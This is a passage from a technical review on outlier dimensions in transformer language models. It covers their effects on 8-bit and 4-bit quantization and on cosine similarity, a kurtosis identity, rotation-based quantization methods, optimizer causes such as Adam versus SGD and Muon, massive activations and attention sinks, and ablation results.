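| Parameters | 125M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 25.65 | 15.91 | 14.43 | 13.30 | 12.45 |
| 8-bit absmax | 35.84 | 16.82 | 14.98 | 14.13 | 16.48 |
| Increase | 40% | 6% | 4% | 6% | 32% |

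The smallest model degraded most, and it already had two outlier features. The more common one had a median value of −23 but affected only a quarter of the layers. In OPT, another family of Meta models, accuracy on test questions did start to collapse at about 6.7 billion parameters.

Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, tested whether size was responsible. They trained 6-billion-parameter models with the same architecture, varying the weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the dropout (randomly switching off units), the gradient clipping (a cap on the gradient's length) and the 16-bit number format. By the Dettmers criterion, none of these models had any outlier dimensions, and neither did their fully trained models, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters. That model averaged 77.31 on eight tasks before 8-bit quantization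 and 77.39 after. OPT-66B, the closest OPT model in size, lost about 42% on a similar set of tasks.

So scale alone does not produce these outliers, but it is harder to tell from this study which training choices do. Strong weight decay, gradient clipping and the bf16 number format all made models more robust to quantization, but even the worst 6-billion-parameter variant lost only 1.73%, nowhere near OPT's collapse. However, Ahmadian and colleagues stopped training the variants early, while the damage was still growing.

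Their finding of no outliers also depends on the fixed threshold of 6. With a relative threshold of four standard deviations above each token's mean, they found seven outlier dimensions in the fully trained 6-billion-parameter model, affecting 66% of positions. Yet quantization lowered the model's average score only from 72.67 to 72.18. Dimensions can evidently stand out without being large enough to break 8-bit arithmetic.

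*On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) still repeats the old threshold of 6.7 billion parameters. It also calls the outliers massive activations, although Sun and colleagues had found that the two occupy different dimensions in LLaMA2.

### Do outlier features and rogue dimensions coincide?

A single dimension can both distort similarity measures and break quantization. XLNet's dimension 667, which averages 180 in the last layer, would leave absmax quantization with a gap of 1.42 between adjacent levels. If the ordinary entries are normally distributed, nearly two thirds of them would round to zero.

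A column can pass the outlier-feature threshold yet hardly affect cosine similarity. Suppose a model has 4,096 dimensions, and the ordinary ones have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A column that is 6 for every token adds $36/(36+4{,}095)$, or 0.009, to the expected cosine of unrelated tokens. A column that is −40 for every token adds 0.28. The most common outlier feature in the 6.7-billion-parameter model had a median of −40, so it could well have been a rogue dimension at the point where Dettmers and colleagues measured it.

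An outlier feature's sign also affects how much it raises the mean cosine. Each of the six outlier features in that model was either always positive or always negative, which raises the mean. In the 762-million-parameter GPT-2, the two outlier features each took both signs, so they would have contributed less.

Researchers in the two literatures also measure at different points. Timkey and van Schijndel measure the output of each layer, whereas Dettmers and colleagues measure the inputs to the matrix multiplications. These points are the same in BERT, but GPT-2 and most later models have a normalization step between them, and its learned scale can enlarge or shrink any column.

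Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025), in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, examined this step. In the first layer of LLaMA-13B, the number of outlier columns rose sharply as the hidden state passed through normalization. Standardizing each token created no new outlier columns, but multiplying by the learned scale did. Replacing the scales responsible with the average scale reduced the number. A dimension can therefore be ordinary in the residual stream, where Timkey and van Schijndel would have measured it, and an outlier in the input to the next block.

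Raman and colleagues also use a different criterion. A column's mean must be at least four standard deviations above the average of the whole table, and the column's own standard deviation must be below one third. Timkey and van Schijndel describe rogue dimensions as having very high variance, which means many would probably fail the second condition.

GPT-2 appears in both literatures, so we can look for overlap there. In the smallest version, Dettmers and colleagues found one outlier feature, which barely met the criterion, with a median of −7 and 6% of positions affected. They don't report its coordinate, but layer 11 of that model has three rogue dimensions of nearly equal weight, so at least two of these were not outlier features by the Dettmers criterion. This is partly because the thresholds allow the smallest model only one outlier feature.

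Raman and colleagues locate GPT-2's massive activations at coordinates 1591 and 506. The smallest GPT-2 has only 768 dimensions, so they must have used a larger version, and their coordinates can't be matched against Timkey and van Schijndel's results.

A direct test would use one model and one set of texts, list the outlier features and the rogue dimensions at both measuring points, and compare their coordinates. We have not found such a test, or any evidence that one kind of outlier causes the other.

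The closest result concerns image models. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) reports that the tokens that hamper quantization have high cosine similarity to each other, even across different images. It attributes this to their largest values falling in the same columns. If two vectors each have one huge entry, their cosine is close to 1 when the entries share a coordinate and a sign, and close to 0 when the coordinates differ. Ordinary tokens in these models had low similarity, so the result links quantization outliers to the cosine of a few special tokens, not the mean cosine of all tokens.

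### An identity that links outliers to similarity

There is also an exact mathematical relation between large columns and similar tokens. It comes from He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, who measure outliers by kurtosis. For a table $X$ with $n$ tokens and $d$ dimensions, let $s_j$ be the root mean square of column $j$. Then

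$$\mathrm{Kurt}(X) = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^4}{\big(\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^2\big)^2}.$$

Kurtosis in this sense is 1 when all columns are equally large and $d$ when all but one are zero. Multiplying the whole table by a constant doesn't change the kurtosis, so we can assume the average squared entry is 1.

The derivation uses two tables of inner products. The feature Gram matrix, $X^\top X$, compares every column with every other. The input Gram matrix, $XX^\top$, compares every token with every other. The trace of a product (the sum of its diagonal entries) stays the same when the last factor moves to the front, so

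$$\mathrm{tr}(X^\top X\,X^\top X) = \mathrm{tr}(XX^\top XX^\top).$$

For a symmetric matrix, the trace of its square is the sum of its squared entries. The two Gram matrices therefore have equal sums of squares. The diagonal entries of the feature matrix are $n s_j^2$, and their squares add up to $n^2 d\,\mathrm{Kurt}(X)$. Separating them from the other entries gives the identity:

$$n^2 d\,\mathrm{Kurt}(X) + \sum_{i\neq j}(X^\top X)_{ij}^2 = \sum_{\alpha,\beta}(XX^\top)_{\alpha\beta}^2.$$

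The right side depends only on the tokens' lengths and the angles between them. Suppose every token has squared length $d$, as it does after RMSNorm without a learned scale. If all tokens coincide, each of the $n^2$ entries is $d$ and the sum of their squares is $n^2d^2$. If all tokens are perpendicular, only the $n$ diagonal entries are nonzero and the sum is $nd^2$. Similar tokens therefore make the right side larger, so some term on the left must also increase.

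That something need not be the kurtosis, as three cases with two tokens and two dimensions show:

| Tokens | Cosine | Right side | Kurtosis term | Other entries | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (√2, 0) and (0, √2) | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 1 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| (√2, 0) and (√2, 0) | 1 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 2 |

In the second and third cases the tokens coincide, but only the third has an outlier dimension. He et al. argue that similar inputs tend to raise kurtosis, but acknowledge that the argument is not fully rigorous because correlations between columns could increase instead.

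A large enough kurtosis does require a high mean squared cosine. The sum of the other entries' squares can't be negative, so for tokens of equal length, the kurtosis is at most $d$ times the mean squared cosine, counting each token's cosine with itself. In a model with 2,048 dimensions, a kurtosis of 1,000 would require a mean squared cosine of at least 0.49. The mean cosine could still be near 0 if the large column were positive for half the tokens and negative for the rest.

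This limit may not hold when tokens have unequal lengths. In the invented table at the start of this report, the cell of 1,900 gives a kurtosis of 4.99 out of a possible 5, although the first token is nearly perpendicular to the others. The first token is so long that it accounts for almost all of the right side. This matters in practice because He and colleagues measured kurtosis in the residual stream, where the first token is often far longer than the rest.

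He and colleagues tracked kurtosis and the average similarity between inputs while training a model with 1.2 billion parameters. In one early layer, kurtosis peaked above 1,000 and average similarity peaked above 0.8. Across layers, the two rose and fell together and peaked at similar points in training. This association is good evidence that correlations between columns did not account for the whole effect in this model. But the identity has no causal direction, and they found that the strength of the link depended on the optimizer.

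Kurtosis is also a useful but imperfect guide to quantization damage. In one set of small models, 8-bit quantization raised perplexity from 14.71 to 14.87 in a model with a kurtosis of 1.2, and from 16.00 to 63.4 in a standard model with a kurtosis of 25.6. But a model with a modified attention block and an even higher kurtosis of 28.8 rose only from 14.99 to 17.04.

At 7 billion parameters, a model with a standard design had a kurtosis above 600, while one without the usual normalization layers stayed below 10 and predicted text equally well. This is further evidence that size alone doesn't produce the outliers.

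### What rotation shows

The second and third cases in the small table differ only by a rotation of 45 degrees. The same holds for any number of dimensions. If $R$ is an orthogonal matrix, meaning that $RR^\top$ is the identity, then

$$(XR)(XR)^\top = XRR^\top X^\top = XX^\top.$$

Rotation preserves every inner product between tokens, and therefore all lengths, cosines and Euclidean distances. It also preserves the singular values, so spectral anisotropy and effective rank stay the same. It can change only measures tied to single coordinates, such as kurtosis and the share of cosine that one dimension contributes. For any table, some rotation makes all columns equally large and brings the kurtosis down to 1.

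Parupudi found that one coordinate held 41% of the variance in GPT-2's sentence vectors, and that random pairs of sentences had a mean cosine similarity of 0.996. A suitable rotation would spread the variance evenly, leaving 1/768 (0.13%) in each coordinate, but wouldn't change the mean cosine similarity.

Engineers use such rotations to quantize models. *SignRot* (2026) gives the principle in one line:

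$$Y = XW = (XR)(R^{-1}W).$$

Rotating the activations by a matrix $R$ and applying the inverse rotation to the weights leaves the layer's output unchanged at full precision. $R$ is often a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all $\pm 1/\sqrt{d}$. With 4,096 dimensions, this matrix spreads a single value of 60 into a contribution of $\pm 0.94$ to every coordinate, so the quantizer's range no longer has to cover one huge number.

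Rotation works far better than rescaling when few bits are available. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Meets dLLMs*, tested both approaches on LLaDA-8B, a model that generates text by filling in masked tokens over several steps. With 4-bit weights and activations, the model's average accuracy on five tests fell by 37.3% with SmoothQuant, a rescaling method that shrinks large activation columns and enlarges the matching weights. It fell by 6.6% with QuaRot and 5.1% with DuQuant, which both use rotations. With 8 bits, it fell by 2.5% or less with all three methods.

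SmoothQuant's rescaling also preserves the layer's output at full precision, but it changes cosines because it shrinks some columns more than others. A layer's output can therefore stay the same while the outlier coordinates and cosine similarity of its inputs change.

*Understanding LLM Quantization through Activation-Guided Compensation and Orthogonal Residuals* (Narita and Sato, 2026) describes each persistent outlier column as a constant level shared by all tokens, plus a part that varies from token to token. This description helps separate outlier coordinates from anisotropy. The constant level also raises the mean cosine, and a rotation can shrink the outliers without changing that effect. Suppose six of 4,096 columns have a level of 40. A Hadamard rotation spreads each level across all the coordinates, in contributions of size 0.625. The six contributions to a coordinate could add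 up to 3.75 in the worst case, but with random signs they typically come to about 1.5. The shared part of every token still has a length of 98, as it did before the rotation, so it raises the cosines by the same amount.

A rotation can also gather an outlier into one coordinate instead of spreading it across many. In *OffQ*, Wang, Mueller and colleagues (2026) build on earlier evidence that the extreme tokens in a language model point in nearly the same direction across layers, words and positions. To find this direction, they take the token with the largest single entry from each of many texts and compute the main axis of that set. In Llama 3-8B, one rotation moved nearly all of an outlier token's extreme values into the first coordinate.

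A second rotation then spreads that coordinate's value evenly across all coordinates. In two dimensions, for example, it turns (10, 1) into about (7.78, 6.36), which is a constant 7.07 plus (0.71, −0.71). The quantizer can store the constant separately and use its precision for the remainder. The two rotations move the outlier from several coordinates to one and then to none, without changing the vector's cosine with other vectors.

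When Wang and colleagues computed the main axis from all tokens instead of only the extreme ones, the axis did not isolate the outlier. The direction that causes problems for 4-bit quantization in these models therefore seems specific to a few extreme tokens, so we can infer little from it about whether ordinary tokens have similar representations.

Papers still disagree about how much of the outlier structure is shared across layers. *OffQ* uses one rotation for the inputs to all attention and feed-forward blocks, but *ReSpinQuant* (2026) argues that layers differ in their outliers and that a single rotation limits accuracy. They could both be right if all layers share one dominant direction while smaller outliers vary by layer. *PrismQuant* (2026) instead chooses the rotation to move as much of the activations' squared size as possible into directions that the quantizer can store as constants.

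Rotation moves the information in an outlier column but doesn't remove it, so rotation's success doesn't mean that a model could do without that information. Deleting outlier features severely damages predictions.

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) point out that the mathematics of the architecture suggests no coordinate of the residual stream should be special, since a rotated version could support the same computation. Trained models nevertheless develop outlier coordinates with large values, which Elhage and colleagues provisionally attribute to Adam, the standard training algorithm, because it adjusts its step size separately for each coordinate.

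## What produces outlier dimensions in training?

When training starts, a transformer's weights are random and the coordinates of its residual stream are all about equally large. To produce an outlier dimension, training has to make activations very large along some direction and align that direction with a single coordinate. Token frequency, position and normalization are mainly candidate explanations for the size, while the optimizer is the leading explanation for the alignment.

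Chance seems to determine which coordinate becomes the outlier. Kovaleva and colleagues found that the outliers in two releases of the same BERT-base configuration are at different coordinates and have different signs.

### Frequent tokens

In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) ran Wikipedia text through BERT-base, which has two outlier dimensions, 308 and 381. In each layer, they correlated the size of a token's value in these dimensions with the token's frequency in text similar to BERT's training data. The correlation was much higher than for randomly chosen dimensions. It peaked in the early layers for dimension 308 and in the middle layers for dimension 381. Leaving out the special markers that BERT adds to every input didn't change the overall pattern.

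To find out whether frequency causes the outliers, they trained three versions of BERT-medium, a smaller model, from the same initial weights. One version saw a separator token after every sentence. Another saw a separator only after every 256 tokens, which made separators about ten times rarer. For the last version, they kept the sentence separators but replaced many common tokens with random rare ones. They then measured accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, with and without each outlier dimension:

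| Training text | Full model | Without its most damaging outlier | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separator after every sentence | 79.6 | 66.9 | 12.7 |
| Separator after every 256 tokens | 79.2 | 47.4 | 31.8 |
| Common tokens replaced by rare ones | 76.8 | 74.4 | 2.4 |

The last row supports the frequency hypothesis, since flattening the token distribution nearly removed the effect. The middle row is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, because when the most frequent special token was made ten times rarer, removing the remaining outlier did far more damage. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that this model depended more on its outlier because it had only one.

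The experiment also measures how much removing an outlier dimension hurts the model rather than how large the outlier is, so it would miss a huge dimension that the model could do without. Random rare words corrupt the training text, and the researchers acknowledge that the smaller drop in performance may partly reflect a worse model.

Outside language, they found no outliers in a protein model or an audio model, and they attribute this to vocabularies of only 30 to 40 tokens. But they found two in a Vision Transformer, which reads patches of images and has no vocabulary, so a skewed distribution of words can't be the only cause. Removing both outliers cut the model's accuracy on a test with 100 image classes from 92.5% to 84.9%.

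### Position and punctuation

Another proposal traces outlier dimensions to position embeddings, the learned vectors that BERT and RoBERTa add to each token to mark its place in the text. Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, found that dimension 588 had the largest value in every RoBERTa token vector they examined. The same dimension also had the largest value in 99.8% of the position embeddings from the fourth onward.

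The match is less exact in BERT, where only the first position's embedding had the outlier, yet the outlier appeared at every token after the first LayerNorm. LayerNorm processes each token separately, so it can't copy a value from the first token to the others. Its learned scale and bias must have produced the outlier at those tokens.

Luo and colleagues also trained RoBERTa from scratch with and without position embeddings. The normal model developed an outlier, this time at dimension 81, which held the largest value in 83% of the vectors. The model without position embeddings had no outliers, but its perplexity was 354.0, compared with 4.3 for the normal model. Without position embeddings, RoBERTa has no information about word order and learns very little, so the outliers could be missing because training failed.

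Two further findings cast doubt on position embeddings as the general cause. Kovaleva and colleagues set the outlier coordinates to zero in BERT's input embeddings, including the position embeddings, and still found the distortion in later layers. This shows only that a trained BERT can produce its outliers without the embeddings' contribution, since the embeddings might still have started the process during training. The Llama models provide stronger evidence, because they have massive activations but add no position vector to the residual stream. They encode position by rotating vectors inside the attention block instead.

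A token's position still affects its values in rogue dimensions. In all four models Timkey and van Schijndel plotted, the first token, the full stop or both had values in these dimensions that stood apart from those of other tokens. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, pairs of tokens at position 0 had a mean cosine similarity above 0.99, even though the words could differ. The mean for tokens at other positions was 0.623 in GPT-2 and 0.564 in RoBERTa.

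These observations don't separate position from frequency very well, because the full stop is also one of the most common tokens, and the first token of a BERT input is always the same marker. Puccetti and colleagues think both may play a role, because removing one of RoBERTa's outlier dimensions does the most harm in layers 4 to 6, and removing the other does the most harm in layers 10 and 11.

### Normalization

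Kovaleva and colleagues traced BERT's outliers to the learned scales and biases of the LayerNorm that ends each layer. When they trained their own BERT-medium, the outliers appeared by about step 50,000, around the time the model's predictions began to improve. The learning-rate warm-up also ended at about that step, so the timing alone is weak evidence about the cause.

Models can develop outliers without learned scales and biases. He et al. trained models with LayerNorm, with RMSNorm and with a version of RMSNorm that has no trainable weights. All of them developed outliers, and the version without trainable weights reached the highest kurtosis. Elhage et al. had obtained a similar result with a single learned scale shared by all coordinates. The large scales and biases in BERT are therefore only one way a model can carry outliers.

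Normalizing itself seems to contribute to outlier dimensions. He et al. designed a transformer block without the usual normalization layers. It shrinks its output before adding it to the residual stream, and normalizes only the queries and keys inside attention to keep training stable. At 1.2 billion parameters, this model and the standard one both reached a perplexity of 13.9, but its kurtosis rose to only about 20, far below the standard model's peak.

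The paper does not fully explain what produces outlier dimensions in training. Its best lead is the identity linking kurtosis to token similarity, since shrinking the block outputs also kept tokens from becoming too alike during training.

### Why the optimizer matters

The Adam optimizer changes each weight $w$ by

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m$ is a running average of the weight's gradient and $v$ is a running average of the squared gradient. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Since every weight has its own $v$, weights with small gradients move about as far as weights with large ones.

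This makes Adam's updates depend on the choice of coordinates. Suppose a model has two weights and the first gradient is (1, 0.1). Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows the gradient, steps along (1, 0.1). Adam's first step is along (1, 1), because dividing each entry by its own size leaves only the sign. If we describe the same problem in axes turned by 45 degrees, along (1, 1) and (1, −1), the gradient becomes (0.78, 0.64). Adam again steps along (1, 1), but that direction is (1, 0) in the original axes. SGD would take the same step as before.

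Elhage and colleagues arrived at this candidate cause by ruling out others in a model with 200 million parameters. After excluding the learned scales of LayerNorm, they tested whether rounding errors favor certain coordinates by rotating a trained model's residual stream and adjusting the weights to match. The predictions barely changed. Unlike the kurtosis in the previous section, theirs is computed over the entries of one token's vector. A vector pointing in a random direction scores 3.

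They then trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks. In one model, every block used the same rotation. Its residual stream had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3, but the outliers reappeared when the vectors were rotated into the coordinates that the blocks work in, which are also the coordinates in which the weights are stored and Adam scales its steps. In another model, each connection had its own rotation, and only slight outliers remained. Both models learned as well as the ordinary one, so training doesn't depend on having outlier coordinates.

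Adam was still only the most likely remaining cause, not a proven one. A later experiment compared it directly with SGD with momentum in a language model with 12 million parameters. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 throughout training with SGD, although SGD took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

He and colleagues tested a more practical alternative called SOAP. It runs AdamW, the common version of Adam with weight decay, in rotated coordinates that it keeps adapting to the gradients. They trained models of 125 million parameters and averaged kurtosis, in their own sense with a minimum of 1, over the layers:

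| Architecture | AdamW | AdamW, larger $\epsilon$ | SOAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with LayerNorm | 61.4 | 43.6 | 5.1 |
| Gated attention | 28.8 | 16.0 | 16.7 |
| Without the usual normalization | 12.0 | 6.0 | 1.2 |

In their list of successive changes, replacing AdamW with SOAP lowers the standard model's kurtosis from 43.6 to 5.1. But the SOAP run also returned to the smaller $\epsilon$, so the fairer comparison is with AdamW's 61.4 at that setting. SOAP improved the standard model's perplexity from 15.40 to 14.80. After 8-bit quantization, perplexity was 59.0 with AdamW and 16.43 with SOAP.

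A larger $\epsilon$ weakens Adam's separate scaling of each parameter's updates. It lowered kurtosis in all three architectures, as expected if that scaling causes outlier dimensions. At 7 billion parameters, it kept kurtosis below 10 in the standard model but slowed learning considerably.

These experiments are strong evidence that Adam's separate scaling of each parameter is a main cause of outlier coordinates, at least in small models. They are much weaker evidence on whether the optimizer creates the underlying large direction, because kurtosis can fall while the mean cosine stays high, as with rotation.

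### The life cycle of a massive activation

The most detailed explanation concerns massive activations, the extreme values at a few tokens. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun and colleagues traced these values through several Llama and Qwen models. They count attention and feed-forward blocks separately, so a 32-layer model has 64 blocks.

| Model | Number of blocks | Blocks that create the values | Blocks that cancel them |
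|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 | 70 and 72 |

All of the blocks listed are feed-forward blocks. In these models, such a block takes a token's normalized vector $h$ and computes

$$F(h) = W_{\mathrm{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\mathrm{gate}}h)\odot W_{\mathrm{up}}h\big).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entrywise multiplication, and SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged. In the block that creates massive activations, SiLU has little effect on the tokens that develop them. The output for those tokens is therefore close to a sum of products of two linear functions of $h$, which is quadratic in $h$.

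In most dimensions this produces nothing unusual. In the few affected dimensions, a single input direction $s$ dominates, and the output in dimension $k$ is approximately

$$F(h)_k \approx \lambda_k (s\cdot h)^2 = \lambda_k\, d\cos^2(s,h),$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the strength of the amplification and $s$ has length 1. The second form follows because normalization gives $h$ a length of $\sqrt{d}$. With $d$ = 4,096, a token whose cosine with $s$ is 0.5 receives $1{,}024\,\lambda_k$, while a token with a cosine of 0.05 receives about $10\,\lambda_k$. Squaring turns a tenfold difference in alignment into a hundredfold difference in output.

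The direction $s$ is nearly the same for all affected dimensions, so they become large at the same tokens and in almost fixed proportions.

In these models, each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the first token attends entirely to itself. Attention therefore applies the same linear map to the first token in every text, and in the trained models this map turns the token toward $s$. Almost every token in the vocabulary develops massive activations at position 0 (99.65% in Llama 2 7B and 99.93% in Qwen3 8B). The exceptions are mainly rare characters whose embeddings are still close to their initial random values.

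Periods and line breaks produce outliers in a similar way. Their embeddings align with the learned scale of RMSNorm, which makes their normalized vectors unusually large. In many early-layer attention heads, each of these tokens then attends mostly to itself, so it undergoes much the same transformation as the first token. This accounts for both triggers that Timkey and van Schijndel noticed, at least in models that read from left to right. In BERT, every token can attend to every other, so the argument about the first token doesn't apply.

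The values stay in the residual stream through the middle blocks, which typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same dimensions. Near the end, one or more blocks write values of about the same size as the original ones and the opposite sign, which brings the total back to normal.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a compatible account based on Qwen3-4B. In that model, the values arise in layer 7, mainly from the feed-forward block, and the learned scale of the normalization before that block affects how large they become. The paper's title is slightly too general, because Sun and colleagues found that some models have two blocks that create these values.

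The quadratic amplifier isn't essential either. Sun and colleagues trained several 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models on 100 billion tokens each. The largest activation in the standard version was 3,818. When they replaced each feed-forward block with a single linear layer, which can't square its input, the largest activation was still 688. With attention blocks only, it was 637. In both of these versions, the values built up over several layers instead of appearing at once.

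The size of the values also isn't tied to how well a model predicts. Without weight decay, the largest activation rose to 12,275, while perplexity rose only from 10.1 to 10.4. The larger activation agrees with Ahmadian and colleagues' finding that weight decay makes models easier to quantize.

### Artifact or function?

Researchers disagree about whether massive activations are a side effect of the architecture or serve a purpose. Much of the argument involves attention sinks, tokens (usually including the first) that receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. After normalization, a token with massive activations has almost the same representation in every text, which makes it a convenient fixed target for attention.

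Sun and colleagues tried to remove each phenomenon separately by changing the design of their 7-billion-parameter model. The sink ratio in the table measures how common attention sinks are.

| Change | Perplexity | Largest activation | Sink ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 3,818 | 46.0% |
| Extra normalization of each block's output | 9.8 | 520 | 44.7% |
| The same, but with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 92 | 42.0% |
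| A bounded function applied to each entry in place of normalization | 10.0 | 153 | 61.0% |
| A gate on each attention head, set by the current hidden state | 10.1 | 186 | 6.4% |
| Training only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 38,470 | 13.0% |

Several of these models predict text as well as the original, with activations 20 to 40 times smaller. The changes to normalization leave the sinks in place, so sinks don't require massive activations. In the last row, activations are ten times as large, but there are far fewer sinks. The study concludes that massive activations and sinks occur together because of the usual design, in which blocks read a normalized copy of the residual stream and add an unnormalized output to it.

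The gating result suggests that sinks let a head add very little when it has nothing useful to contribute, because it can place its attention on the first token. If an explicit gate can reduce the head's output, the sink is no longer necessary, and the massive activations shrink as well. A gate that doesn't depend on the current hidden state had much less effect and left activations of about 1,800 to 1,900.

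*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) argues for the opposite view. Its experiment is based on the idea that the residual stream has two conflicting functions, which are to hold intermediate results and to preserve the answer. If massive activations exist only because of this conflict, separating the two functions should remove them.

Vemula therefore gave the model two streams. Blocks can write to and erase from the scratch stream $D$. The commitment stream $C$ only accumulates, and by the end of training the model makes its predictions from $C$ alone. After each block, a gate $c_\ell$ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the scratch stream to add:

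$$C_\ell = C_{\ell-1} + c_\ell\,P(D_\ell),$$

where $P$ is a learned linear map. These are the results for models with 290 million parameters:

| Stream | Largest dimension relative to the median | Concentration on first token |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 28.3 | 1.01 |
| Standard model with normalized queries and keys | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| Commitment stream | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| Commitment stream, stronger penalty on adding to it | 6.3 | 4.69 |
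| Scratch stream | 17.8 | 2.63 |

The commitment stream developed an outlier dimension, smaller than the standard model's but much more concentrated on the first token. Concentration is the dimension's size at the first token divided by its size over all tokens. Penalizing additions to the stream increased the concentration. A model with 160 million parameters gave a similar result. Vemula concludes that the feature has a function, because it returns in whichever stream the model predicts from.

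The experiment doesn't establish this, because the outlier may have been copied from one stream to the other. The commitment stream receives its contents from the scratch stream through a map that starts out as the identity, and both streams have their outlier at coordinate 22. The blocks also still read a normalized copy of the scratch stream, so the experiment didn't remove the design feature that Sun and colleagues hold responsible.

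The model with normalized queries and keys even supports the artifact view, because it had almost no concentration on the first token and still predicted about as well as the others. All models of this size had perplexities between 55.4 and 57.7. The standard model's outlier was also no larger at the first token than elsewhere, so it wasn't a typical massive activation. Vemula trained each model only once and notes that larger models might behave differently.

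The two positions can be reconciled, because massive activations can have a function without being necessary. The gating experiment indicates that they help with something useful in ordinary models, and that a model can do the same thing another way.

Reducing their influence in a trained model can even improve accuracy slightly. When Shi and colleagues masked some of the dimensions that normalization amplifies most before attention, the accuracy of a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B rose from 53.77% to 54.32% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and from 86.69% to 87.54% on a set of science questions. They recommend weakening attention sinks rather than eliminating them.

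### Have newer designs removed the outliers?

Massive activations are still present in Qwen3, released in 2025 (see the block numbers above). Gated attention looks like a promising remedy, but the results depend on how the model is trained. When He et al. tested an earlier form of gating, kurtosis was only 4.5 with the original settings but 28.8 without dropout.

Among newer optimizers, Muon is the most relevant. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) describes how it works. Muon averages the gradients of a whole weight matrix into a matrix $M$ and takes a step along an approximation of $(MM^\top)^{-1/2}M$, instead of scaling each weight separately. If a rotation $R$ turns $M$ into $RM$, the step becomes

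$$(RMM^\top R^\top)^{-1/2}RM = R\,(MM^\top)^{-1/2}M,$$

which is the original step, rotated. Muon therefore has no preferred coordinates, and if Adam's preference for them causes outlier coordinates, Muon should produce fewer. One reason for caution is that developers typically still use Adam for the embeddings and biases, which could bring the preference back.

Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, using a Muon variant called MuonClip. But the available comparison of outliers comes from fine-tuning. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) reports small differences, with lower activation kurtosis for Muon than for Adam on four benchmarks. Muon's models also lost less accuracy under 4-bit quantization on six of eight benchmarks, including one where their kurtosis was slightly higher. Fine-tuning starts from existing weights, so these results are weak evidence about models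 trained with Muon from the beginning, and they don't show how large the outliers are in Kimi K2.

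## Does the model need its outlier dimensions?

Researchers can train models that have no large outliers and still predict well, but that doesn't show whether an existing model relies on its outliers. The usual test is ablation, which means overwriting a dimension, typically with zero, and measuring how much the output changes. The results range from almost no effect to complete collapse.

### The conflicting results

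Timkey and van Schijndel asked whether the dimensions that dominate cosine similarity also dominate a model's predictions. In the last four layers of each model, they zeroed one dimension at a time and compared the predicted probabilities before ($P$) and after ($P'$) using KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\Vert\,P') = \sum_w P(w)\log\frac{P(w)}{P'(w)}.$$

This is 0 when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as tokens that were likely under $P$ become unlikely under $P'$. They averaged it over 10,000 predictions. In the last layer of GPT-2 and XLNet, the dimensions that dominated cosine similarity had a negligible effect on the predictions. This mismatch between influence on cosine similarity and effect on predictions was milder in BERT.

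Kovaleva and colleagues got a very different result with BERT-base. Each of its two outlier dimensions has a learned scale and bias in the final LayerNorm of each of the 12 layers, for a total of 48 parameters out of 110 million. Setting all 48 to zero in models fine-tuned for a task lowered accuracy on MNLI from 84.1% to 56.2%, and the score on a sentence-similarity test from 88.8 to 44.7. Disabling random pairs of other dimensions had almost no effect. Puccetti and colleagues repeated the experiment with five fine-tuning runs and saw MNLI accuracy fall from 84.5% to 58.4%.

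Dettmers and colleagues zeroed the outlier features in the inputs to the attention projections of larger models. No model had more than seven of these features, but zeroing them raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%. Zeroing seven random dimensions raised it by 0.1%.

The results conflict most directly for XLNet. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled two of its dimensions and the loss rose from 5.2 to 8.4. However, they chose the two that did the most damage, which may not be the ones that dominate cosine similarity. Puccetti and colleagues count a dimension as an outlier only if removing it hurts MNLI accuracy at least five times as much as removing others, so their outliers matter by definition.

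### One layer or all of them

Much of the disagreement comes from how many layers the researchers changed. Kovaleva and colleagues found that disabling BERT's two outlier dimensions in the last layer alone did not disrupt the model, which fits the results of Timkey and van Schijndel. Disabling them in the last two layers raised the loss from 2.30 to 2.67, and disabling them in all twelve raised it to 4.53.

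Disabling them in the first layer alone also had little or no effect, probably because each LayerNorm in BERT has its own scale and bias, so the next layer can recreate a large value lost in the previous one. No layer can recreate it if the scale and bias for these dimensions are zero in every layer.

The layers also differ in how much they depend on each dimension. In BERT, dimension 381 matters most in layers 4 to 6 and dimension 308 matters most near the end, which follows the pattern Puccetti and colleagues found in RoBERTa. An experiment on the last four layers would mostly miss the effect of dimension 381.

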